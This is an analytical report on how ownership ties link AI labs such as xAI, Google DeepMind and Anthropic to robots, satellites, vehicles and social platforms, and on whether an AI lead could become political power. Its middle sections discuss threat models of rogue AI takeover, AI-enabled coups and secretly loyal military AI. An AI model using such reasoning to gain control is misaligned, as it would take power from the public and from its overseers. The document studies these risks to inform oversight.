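# Cross-holdings linking frontier AI labs to robotics, satellites, vehicles and social platforms

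## AI labs and the businesses attached to them

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also own, or share an owner with, businesses in other industries. Elon Musk's AI company xAI belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX, which also runs the Starlink satellite internet network and the social platform X. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, owns the AI lab Google DeepMind and controls the driverless taxi company Waymo. Meta trains AI models and runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon has a unit that builds AI models, as well as warehouse robots, a robotaxi company and a new satellite network.

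These holdings bear on a dispute over whether a clear lead in AI could be turned into political power. Those who doubt it argue that the leader would still lack machines to act with in the physical world and a way to reach the public. Groups like Musk's and Alphabet's seem to have both, so the question is how much of each they own and control.

### What a frontier AI lab is and what it sells

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which engineers feed it very large amounts of text, images and code, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both need large numbers of specialised chips, which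 are kept in data centres.

The word "frontier" has no agreed cut-off. SpaceX's IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), defines a frontier model as a leading-edge large language model "such as Grok", which is xAI's own product. That definition doesn't help much in deciding which labs qualify. In practice people go by test scores and rankings, and the order can change within months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published in June, placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead could be fleeting.

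AI labs mainly sell access to their models. SpaceX lists a fairly typical range for Grok, with several levels of subscription for individuals, separate packages for small teams and large organisations, and a version for government customers. Software developers pay for an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. The mix varies from lab to lab. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns around 80 per cent of its revenue from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, and many of those businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google and other cloud providers.

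Labs are also very large buyers, and they do not always own the data centres they depend on. Semafor reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX, whose models compete directly with its own, $1.25 billion a month over three years for computing capacity at Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee.

### A lab on its own and a lab inside a larger company

A lab that has only models and data centres produces digital output such as text, images, code and instructions to other software. This output can do a great deal of office work, but it can move a crate or carry a passenger only if another party connects the model to a machine and lets it run. That party can usually refuse, set conditions or switch to another supplier. The lab also depends on others to reach the public, because people have to choose to open its app, typically on a phone whose hardware and operating system come from other firms.

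An AI lab inside a larger company can draw on profits from the company's other businesses, while a lab without that support has to get the money from investors and customers. SpaceX reports its AI business, which includes X, as a separate segment. According to SpaceX, that segment lost about $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, while the segment that contains Starlink made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. That profit did not cover the AI loss, and SpaceX as a whole lost money from operations that year. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX put $7.7 billion of capital spending into AI, more than three times what it spent on rockets and satellites together.

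A social platform can also give an AI lab data and customers. SpaceX calls X a "distribution and data engine" for its AI. Grok draws on current posts, and X's users find it inside a service they already use. A company that starts with only a chatbot has to build an audience from nothing, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or pay for access to someone else's.

A company that trains AI models and also makes cars or robots can use its models in them without negotiating with an outside firm. But sister businesses often have their own managers, engineers and customers, and they may prefer software built for their own purpose to the general model the lab sells. Businesses with the same owner can therefore work almost entirely apart.

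### Groups, cross-holdings and voting shares

A group is a set of businesses, including the AI lab, under one parent company or one controlling person. Alphabet is easy to classify because it is the parent of Google, Google DeepMind and Waymo, though outside investors own part of Waymo. The Musk companies are harder to classify. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, and SpaceX then acquired the combined business, so the three are now one company. Tesla, the electric car maker, remains a separate company with its own shareholders, but CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026) reported in October that committees of independent directors at Tesla and SpaceX were exploring a merger.

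Treating Tesla as part of the same group as SpaceX is a judgement call. The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026) notes that Musk leads both companies and has a major stake in each, but he controls a majority of the votes only at SpaceX. His leadership of both is a reason to group them, while Tesla's board and other shareholders are reasons not to.

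In this report, a cross-holding is any tie of ownership or shared control between an AI lab and another business. In corporate finance, the word often has a narrower sense, two companies that each own shares in the other. The tie can be a merger, as with xAI and SpaceX, a common owner, as with SpaceX and Tesla, or a minority stake, as with Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. A supply contract alone does not count, so Anthropic's rental of computing capacity from SpaceX is not a cross-holding.

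Amazon's satellites are a borderline case. Amazon (2026) announced in December that it had bought another 120 launches from the rocket company Blue Origin. Jeff Bezos founded both companies and controls Blue Origin, but owns only a minority of Amazon. Because the companies share an owner, this is a cross-holding in the broad sense, but Blue Origin is not part of the Amazon group, and Amazon buys launches under contract, as other customers do.

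Who controls a company depends largely on its voting shares, which entitle their holders to vote on company matters, above all the election of directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Companies may issue several classes of share with different numbers of votes. At SpaceX, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Suppose a company's founder owns 20 shares with ten votes each and the public owns 100 shares with one vote each. The founder then has a sixth of the shares (20 of 120) but two thirds of the votes (200 of 300), enough to win any ordinary ballot against everyone else combined.

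A share may also carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class that has the same financial rights as ordinary shares and is held mainly by the company's strategic business partners. Anthropic's founders hold, through a company, a single share that has no claim on profits but carries slightly more than half of the votes on most matters. A trust separately elects most of the board. The amount each investor has put into Anthropic therefore reveals very little about who controls it.

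### Over-the-air updates and robot foundation models

A lab's work could reach machines already in use through an over-the-air update, which is new software that the maker sends over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. The maker puts the software on its servers with a digital signature. The device downloads it, checks the signature to confirm where it came from, and installs it. Phones have worked this way for years. Tesla updates its cars this way too, and has corrected faults that led to official safety recalls without asking owners to visit a garage.

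Such updates are useful to a group with an AI lab because they are fast. Building a million new machines takes years, while changing the software on a million existing ones may take days or weeks, if their chips are powerful enough for the new version. The maker's control over updates varies by product. A phone's owner can often postpone an update, while a robotaxi company that owns its fleet doesn't need permission from outside owners. Google writes the Android operating system, but other manufacturers build most Android phones and send out most of the system updates for them.

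A robot foundation model is one AI model trained to run many kinds of robot. Engineers program a traditional factory robot for one task on one machine and have to reprogram it for a new task. A robot foundation model takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary language, and produces the robot's movements. Developers train it on recordings of robots and people at work, and often on simulations, then adapt it to a particular robot. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are an example.

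Such models matter to the labs because they turn part of robotics into the kind of problem labs already work on. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers the "brain" harder to make than the robot itself. To pick up a glass without breaking it, for example, the system has to work out how firmly to grip, what path to follow and how fast to move. Altman's ranking should be treated with some caution because his company's strength is in AI models. Even a good model also needs a robot to control before it can do physical work.

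### Who has what

The table gives the position in early December 2026. It covers the four groups, with OpenAI and Anthropic for contrast.

| Group or company | AI lab | Robots and vehicles | Satellites and rockets | Channels to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk companies | xAI, inside SpaceX (Grok) | Tesla's cars, robotaxis and Optimus humanoid robot | SpaceX's Starlink satellites and its rockets | X; the Grok app |
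| Alphabet | Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Waymo's driverless taxis; AI models for robots | No satellite internet network of its own | Google Search, YouTube, the Android phone system, the Chrome browser |
| Meta | In-house lab | Robotics research; no vehicles | No satellite internet network of its own | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp; smart glasses |
| Amazon | In-house lab; minority stake in Anthropic | Warehouse robots; Zoox robotaxis | Amazon Leo satellites, on other companies' rockets | Online store; Alexa voice assistant; Prime Video |
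| OpenAI | The company itself (ChatGPT) | Humanoid robot in development | None | ChatGPT; own devices in development |
| Anthropic | The company itself (Claude) | None | None | Claude apps; cloud providers' services |

The assets in the table either exist or are under development, and some are much further along than others. Starlink already has millions of paying customers. Amazon Leo is much newer. *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* (Neenan, 2026) reports that on December 3 Amazon still expected to offer satellite broadband by the end of the year. Amazon has no rockets and buys launches from several companies. It names SpaceX, which owns Starlink, as one of them.

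The entries also differ in kind. Amazon uses its warehouse robots in its own buildings, whereas Tesla sells most of its cars to private owners. Meta's smart glasses, which it makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, are both a wearable device and a channel for information. Android is phone software, and other companies build most of the phones that run it.

OpenAI's row is the most likely to change. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) reported that the company plans to unveil its humanoid robot in 2027, with early units meant for industry and construction and home use still years away. Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also spoken of a "family of devices" built around its models, without giving a release date. OpenAI is thus trying to build some of what the groups already have, starting from a product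 that very many people use.

The two contrast cases, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have cross-holdings. Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own smaller minority stakes in Anthropic. All three investors have cloud services and consumer products. A minority investor can supply money, computing capacity and customers, but it cannot normally order the lab to put its models into the investor's machines. Nor can the lab make the investor hand over those machines.

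## The argument that better AI alone does not bring power

Several writers have drawn on AI labs' dependence on other companies to argue that even a large lead in AI would not bring political power. The people who held such a lead would form an AI-advantaged group, meaning a small set of people with private access to AI clearly better than anyone else's. A lab's executives could form one, and so could a few senior officials. ("Group" on its own still means a set of businesses.)

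The bottleneck argument is the claim that such people would still lack the means to act. It rests on four premises:

1. Power over a country requires physical means and access to people.
2. An AI lab has neither.
3. Getting them takes years, is visible and needs the cooperation of many people.
4. Others therefore have time to respond.

Premise 2 covers two gaps. The physical gap is a lack of machines, factories and networks that act on the material world, and the distribution gap is a lack of established channels that reach many people.

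Most defenses of these premises were written about either an AI system that escapes human control or how fast AI will change the economy. Unlike an escaped AI system, a company has bank accounts, property, employees and a legal identity, so some of the premises apply to it better than others.

### Intelligence and resources

The first two premises come from an essay in which Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, explains why he does not fear an AI takeover. Lee wrote that intelligence helps, but that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would control none of these at the start.

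Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* develops this argument in a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The review disputes their frequent comparison of the contest between AI and humanity to chess. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind. The review also cites the Second World War, when physicists such as Enrico Fermi and codebreakers such as Alan Turing helped the Allies win, yet none of them gained much political power. Only governments could mobilise the resources to enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages, and political leaders stayed in charge of the war.

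These cases support premise 1, but they give weaker support to premise 2 when the AI belongs to a company. The review contrasts a rogue AI with "governments, large corporations, and other powerful institutions", and Alphabet is a large corporation. The review also describes wealth and fame as at least as important as raw intelligence for gaining political power, and Elon Musk has both.

Lee appears to have addressed access to people in a reply to a reader under another Understanding AI essay. According to the reply, people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to them, and talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone in person. That fairly describes a newly built system trying to recruit helpers. The owner of a large social platform, however, already has an audience,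 although reaching people still falls far short of persuading them.

Premise 1 also does not specify how much physical force is needed to seize power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, often by making success look inevitable. Armed forces in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The force needed therefore depends heavily on what everyone else does, so there is no fixed threshold for the number of robots or vehicles.

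### Time, visibility and cooperation

Much of the support for premise 3 comes from work on how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates three stages. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion is the product's spread, beginning with early adopters and continuing as people adapt to it. A lab can be far ahead in invention while very little of its technology is in use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion in safety-critical fields to trail technical capability by decades, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit its speed.

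That is a forecast about whole economies, where thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries must each decide whether to adopt a new system. A company that puts its own model into its own warehouses needs far fewer people to agree, though regulators may still block it. A slow start also doesn't determine the later pace. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is normal.

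Some of Lee's readers raised Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, which compares a large population of AIs to highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Lee replied in Understanding AI that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers would need people's cooperation and would struggle to build a large factory in secret. In most of the developed world, he argued, it would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Recruits with the right skills would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention.

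The obstacles are real, but several of them apply to a newcomer working in secret rather than to an established company. Tesla already has a chief executive who can meet officials, factories with permits, and workers who have no reason to be suspicious because they are making cars. Seeing a factory protects a country only if observers can tell what it is for, and a factory that makes useful products looks the same whatever its owner may later want to use it for.

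Estimates of how long a physical build-up would take vary widely. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Lee about when AI systems could maintain and expand their own physical base, including mines, power plants and chip factories, without any human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20.

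Lee draws on experience with simpler machines. About six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs, human maintenance and thin profit margins held them back, and doesn't think a hardware breakthrough was missing. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities to a worldwide stock of 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable ones.

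Unwritten knowledge could be another obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the staff know was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that work, because automating it is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

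Someone can think highly of AI and still accept premise 3. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin gives up an earlier belief that machine learning was not on track to produce full minds, but still holds that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, gives the example of a rocket, which a million fast AI engineers could design much sooner than a human team, but which somebody would still have to build and test.

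An AI-advantaged group would not need to be completely self-sufficient, because its members are people and can employ others. Cotra and Lee also discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and humans with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, and hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks the number matters a great deal, because if the work that machines cannot do requires only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Automation reduces the number of people that premise 3 describes as "many".

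### Whether others would respond

Lee thinks others would notice and stop any non-state actor that tried to build a top-tier military, long before it became a global threat. His newsletter, Understanding AI, adds that the defenders would have AI too. It predicts that the first superhuman system will be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people and that rival labs will catch up within a few months, so the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best.

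Forethought expects access to the best AI to become more concentrated. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can compete. A lab that automates its own research might pull away from its rivals, and a government might merge projects for national security. Within a lab, executives could keep the strongest models for themselves once they no longer needed human researchers. If Understanding AI is right that rivals catch up in months, a group with better AI would soon lose its advantage, and the bottleneck argument would matter little. The argument matters most if access concentrates as Forethought expects, because other labs could not then be relied on to restore the balance.

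Premise 4 too readily assumes that time to respond will lead to a response. A regulator who watches a robot factory expand for five years gets no useful warning if they see it only as a robot factory. Even a regulator who understands the danger needs the legal power to act and a government willing to use that power against a large employer or an important military supplier.

### Forethought's build-out scenario

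Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four routes to a coup with military AI. Three of them depend on systems that the state's armed forces have already deployed. These systems might be designed to obey a single leader, secretly loyal to someone else, or vulnerable to hacking. In each case the state has built the systems, so the plotters do not need their own factories.

Their fourth route, a rapid, secret build-out of military force, challenges the bottleneck argument most directly. In Forethought's example scenario, a company's AI systems take over the development of AI, and progress speeds up. The systems then automate other office work and later physical work, replace the company's employees and invent years' worth of technology in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up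 as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons and takes power.

This company starts with better AI and no industrial base, so the scenario is consistent with premise 2. It challenges premise 3. Construction is fast because, in Forethought's estimate, AI from one project could contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Robots do the work, so the company does not need thousands of people to cooperate, and there are no workers to report what they see. Forethought agrees with Lee that building a significant military force today is slow and visible, and that the authorities would shut down a private army long before it could challenge a national one. They disagree about what happens once machines can do the designing and manufacturing.

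"Secret" is slightly misleading for most of the scenario. A company cannot secretly raise trillions of dollars or cover large areas with factories, and in the story the government has seen enough to start breaking the company up. But the government fails to anticipate how quickly a civilian industrial base could switch to military production. Others have years to respond, and they do, but the warning that matters comes only at the end.

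This is why Forethought recommends that governments oversee manufacturing machinery according to what it could produce, regardless of its intended function. The same reasoning applies to robots that someone could quickly convert to military use. The standard is demanding because much ordinary industrial equipment can make more than one thing. The scenario also assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can replace manual workers. In April 2025, Forethought described both as far beyond existing systems.

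### How fast production could grow

The build-out needs physical production to grow much faster than it ever has. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories staffed by robots build more robots and factories, doubling in number about once a year with existing physical technology. In the last and most speculative stage, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

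Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates a similar rate for robot-run industry from official statistics. Binder uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The calculation uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might list electricity, ore and machining. Binder replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, adds these to the products the economy must make, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested its output.

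Output would then double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous running. Even if people consumed half of the output, Binder finds that it would double every 20 months.

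These rates describe an economy that already has its robots, and growth would be slower at first. Starting from today's industry, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more of them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* likewise finds that robot output cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories open.

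Binder and Lee disagree less about robots than a one-year doubling time and a 50-year median suggest. Binder thinks robot production could reach tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. From a stock of 30 million, five annual doublings would give nearly a billion, so the whole process might take around a decade, the lower end of Lee's range for going from a good prototype to mass use. They differ mainly over when such a prototype will exist and whether it will be cheap and durable enough to copy. Epoch AI's July newsletter *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) called for closer thought about these physical steps, which forecasts of what follows automated AI research tend to cover only briefly.

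A fast growth rate does not remove the importance of what a company owns at the start. If a stock of machines S doubles every T years, the time it needs to reach a larger number N is

t = T × log₂(N / S)

Suppose the target is a million robots and the stock doubles every year. A company with 1,000 robots needs about ten years, while one with 100,000 needs a little over three. If doubling takes three years, they need about 30 years and ten. In both cases the company with the larger stock saves two thirds of the time, and it skips the early years, when Binder expects growth to be hardest. Existing factories, suppliers and technicians give a similar advantage, although they are harder to put into the formula.

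### Teece on complementary assets

The idea that a technology's owner needs more than the technology itself to profit from it is much older than the debate about AI. The economist David Teece set it out in 1986 in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, a paper on why inventors so often lose out to imitators. His best-known case is the CT scanner, which uses X-rays to make images of the inside of the body. The British company EMI developed the scanner and sold it in the United States in the 1970s, but lacked the training, servicing and sales operation that American hospitals expected. General Electric had all of these and overtook EMI, which left the scanner business within about eight years.

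A complementary asset is something a technology's owner needs, besides the technology itself, to get results from it, such as a factory or a sales network. Teece argued that the profits from an invention depend on how easily rivals can copy it and who holds the complementary assets. An inventor whose work is hard to copy has time to find partners or build the missing assets. If rivals can copy it easily, most of the money tends to go to whoever owns those assets.

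Teece also distinguished assets by how closely they fit the invention. A generic asset, such as a plant that makes running shoes, needs no special adaptation, and an inventor can usually hire one. With a specialised asset, either the invention depends on the asset or the asset depends on the invention. With a cospecialised asset, each depends on the other, as container ships and container ports do. Specialised and cospecialised assets are harder to obtain by contract, because one side may be unable to leave if the other changes its terms. For an AI lab, an ordinary warehouse is close to generic, but a fleet of driverless cars is not, because the driving software, sensors and onboard computers have to suit one another.

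If Understanding AI is right that rival labs catch up within months, AI models are easy to copy, and the owners of machines and distribution should profit from them. If one lab keeps a long lead, it can bargain for assets from a strong position, and perhaps buy or rent what it lacks. A group that owns both the lab and the assets does not need to bargain for them. Teece was writing about profit, though, and the assets that help a company sell a product may be of little use for ruling a country.

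### Why cross-holdings change the argument

Forethought does not dispute premise 2 in its scenario, but argues that a company could fill the gaps very quickly. Cross-holdings give a reason to doubt premise 2 itself. A group that already owns factories, vehicles, satellites or a social platform has already spent the years that premise 3 refers to, and did so in public, with permits and ordinary employees, for commercial reasons. Others would then have as long to respond as the group needs to repurpose those assets. Where an asset runs on software, an over-the-air update might do part of that work in days.

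Lee's position depends on premise 2 remaining true. Replying to a reader in Understanding AI, he agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy was to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure. That warning is about an AI with aims of its own, but the point about infrastructure applies equally to an AI that obeys its owner.

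Another reader suggested that some of this control exists already in Amazon's warehouses, where staff follow software instructions on what to pack, and in Google Maps, which gives directions to millions of drivers. Lee found the examples interesting but had trouble seeing how anyone would get from traffic jams and consumer drones to taking over the world. Large automated systems do direct a great deal of physical activity, so their owners have some physical means. But a company may be well able to disrupt traffic without having any power to govern.

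One of the ways Forethought recommends distributing decisions between companies is to keep successive stages of production in separate hands (vertical disintegration). Musk did the opposite when he merged xAI, X and SpaceX. Whether such a merger closes the physical gap or the distribution gap still depends on what the assets can do and who can direct them.

### The five tests

Owning an asset is only a start. To close a gap, it has to meet five conditions.

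| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Is there enough of it now? | Fifty prototype robots are too few to run a large warehouse. |
| Command | Can someone direct it from the centre, and can the lab's models run it? | A maker can update the cars it has sold, but older ones may lack the chips for a new AI model. |
| Authority | Can one person or a few give the order across the companies involved? | A chief executive who needs another company's board to agree cannot act alone. |
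| Independence | Does it keep working if suppliers, staff or governments withdraw? | A driverless taxi stops earning its keep when nobody charges or repairs it. |
| Fitness | Can it do what a seizure of power would need, as opposed to what customers bought it for? | A robot vacuum cleaner can map a flat but cannot guard it. |

Scale includes only what exists today because the bottleneck argument allows that a company might acquire more later. A planned factory belongs under premise 3, however confident its owner is. How much is enough depends on the task. A few thousand satellites make a very large network, but a few thousand cars are a tiny share of the cars in a big country.

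Command of a fleet requires that a central office can send instructions to the machines and that the lab's models can operate them. Assets often meet only one of these conditions. For example, a central office may be able to instruct every machine in a fleet while the lab's models cannot operate any of them, because the machines run on separate software. In that case, the lab's AI adds nothing to the control the company already had.

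An owner's authority depends on both company law and people. Voting shares provide some of it, but the owner also needs directors, managers and engineers to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. Forethought's concern about replacing staff with AI applies here, because replacing these people with obedient systems leaves fewer who can refuse.

An owner's independence depends on how many outsiders the owner still needs. Cotra wants researchers to track a similar number, but for a whole AI population instead of a single business. Few assets would run for long without electricity, spare parts and communications, so the useful measure is usually how long they could run without outside help.

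Fitness is the easiest to overlook, because it is easy to assume that a large, impressive fleet must be useful. It can also change, since new software might let a robot sold for factory work do other jobs, within the limits of hardware such as whether it has arms or is waterproof. Forethought therefore considers possible uses as well as intended ones.

An asset that fails one test may still narrow a gap. It may also do much to narrow one gap and be irrelevant to the other. For example, a social network does not help move goods.

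A hypothetical company with 20,000 delivery robots in 40 cities shows how the tests work. Each robot is a box on wheels that carries ten kilograms at walking pace and uses cameras to avoid pedestrians. The company's largest shareholder, with 40 per cent of the votes, also controls an AI lab.

The fleet averages 500 robots per city. If each makes ten trips a day, the company can deliver 5,000 small orders per city daily. That is a decent business, but it would not come close to feeding a million people.

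The result on command is mixed. The company's dispatch system already sends every robot its route, so one office can redirect the whole fleet within minutes. The lab's large model could take over deciding which robot goes where. It could not steer the robots, because their onboard computers are too small to run it and a mobile connection is too unreliable for avoiding a child on a bicycle. A smaller model might be able to steer them, but the lab would have to build and test it first.

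The lab owner's authority over the delivery company depends on the other shareholders. With 40 per cent of the votes, the owner may win most ballots if few of the others vote, but they can outvote the owner if they combine. The company also has its own directors, who owe duties to all its shareholders and can refuse a request that benefits only the lab. If the owner bought the rest of the shares and merged the two businesses, these limits would no longer apply, even if the company added no robots.

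The robot fleet has little independence. The robots need charging every night, mechanics to replace worn wheels and batteries, and remote operators to help when they get stuck at a kerb. They also rely on a mobile phone company to carry their signals and on each city's permission to use its pavements. The fleet would shrink over several weeks if the mechanics walked out, and most of it would stop the same day if the phone company cut the connection.

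The fleet's fitness depends on what its owner wants it for. It can move small goods over short distances, which might help to keep a few offices supplied. It cannot climb stairs, open doors, carry people or hold a place against anyone willing to pick up the robots and take them away. Ten times as many robots would increase the fleet's scale, but each would still be slow and light enough for a passer-by to lift.

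## Ownership, common control and contracts

The hypothetical robot company could refuse its largest shareholder because it had other shareholders and directors of its own. Real AI labs have ties to other businesses that range from outright ownership to a rental agreement. The authority test depends on whether one person, or a few, can give an order that both the lab and the other business will follow.

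### Four kinds of tie

Full ownership gives the clearest chain of command. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary appoints its directors and can replace them at short notice. The subsidiary has no outside shareholders who could sue over orders that help the parent at their expense. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The talks ended in 2021 without one, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its own AI research team.

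One person may also be chief executive of two companies that have different shareholders. Most of that person's orders cause no trouble, but an order can benefit one company and harm the other, for example by moving scarce chips or engineers between them. The directors of the company that would be harmed can refuse such an order, and its shareholders can sue if they don't.

A minority investor can vote at shareholder meetings if its shares carry votes, and sometimes gets a board seat, which gives it information and a chance to argue its views. The company's managers still take instructions from their own chief executive.

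A contract binds the parties only on the points it covers. A lab that rents robots for warehouse work cannot send them to do something else unless the contract allows it. If the owner takes the robots back early, the lab may get compensation but still have no robots. Contracts can still give one side considerable leverage, because the other may be badly harmed if supply or payment stops.

| Tie | Who can give an order | Example | Authority test |
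|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | The parent's chief executive and board | SpaceX and X | Passes if one person or a few control the parent |
| Separate companies under one controlling person | That person, subject to each company's board | SpaceX and Tesla | Passes for routine orders, uncertain where the companies' interests conflict |
| Minority stake | The company's own managers | Alphabet and Anthropic | Fails |
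| Contract | Each side, over its own business only | SpaceX and Anthropic | Fails |

The right-hand column describes the usual legal position. In practice, a founder whom investors consider irreplaceable may get more than a minority stake would suggest, and engineers at a wholly owned subsidiary may still refuse an order or resign.

### How xAI, X and SpaceX became one company

Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded xAI the following year. According to SpaceX, xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both xAI and X before the mergers. SpaceX treated both mergers as deals between businesses under common control, and restated its past accounts to include the results of xAI and X.

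The merger therefore gave Musk no new companies to run, but it freed him to move money and people between the ones he had. While xAI was separate, any large transfer from the rocket business would have been a deal between two companies with different investors, but since February 2026 it has been a budget decision inside one company. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's capital spending reached $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the merger, and that $15.8 billion of this went to AI.

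SpaceX owns xAI outright, but some of the computing equipment behind Grok belongs to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm. SpaceX disclosed that xAI subsidiaries lease the equipment under three agreements, with total payments of about $20.2 billion over their lifetimes. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

SpaceX has continued to buy companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

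### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX held its initial public offering on June 12, 2026, according to Fortune. In its June 3 prospectus, SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million Class A shares at $135 each, which would raise about $75 billion. Musk owned most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the offering. Its table of shareholders gives 84.4 per cent because it also counts shares he could acquire within 60 days by exercising stock options, and he had options on 350 million Class B shares. Semafor used 85 per cent, close to the table's pre-offering figure. The 82.4 per cent figure is the best guide to control because unexercised options carry no votes.

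Press figures for Musk's share of the equity (the proportion of all shares, regardless of votes) conflict more. SpaceX's share counts give about 46 per cent after the offering, including 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can already vote but will fully own only if he meets performance and other conditions. The figure is about 36 per cent without those shares, and about 48 per cent with both them and the options. Different choices about what to include may explain some of the conflict.

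Class B shares also carry rights that have nothing to do with the number of votes:

- Their holders elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, so on a board of eight they choose five.
- Nobody can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director without the approval of a majority of the Class B votes.
- Certain mergers and sales need separate Class B approval.

SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities connected with them. A Class B share usually becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk's proportion of Class B grows as other holders sell.

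These rules let someone control SpaceX with a fairly small part of its equity. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists about 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares on October 15, so Class B carried about 87 per cent of all votes. Someone with just over half of the Class B shares, or about a fifth of all SpaceX shares, could choose most of the board.

Musk can therefore direct Grok, X, Starlink and the rockets through SpaceX alone, and the other shareholders cannot outvote him. Whether a board or trust can restrain a founder in practice is a separate question, but the Council of Institutional Investors, in a letter to SpaceX (CII, 2026), objected to the company's combination of governance rules and limits on shareholder lawsuits.

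### Tesla as a separate company

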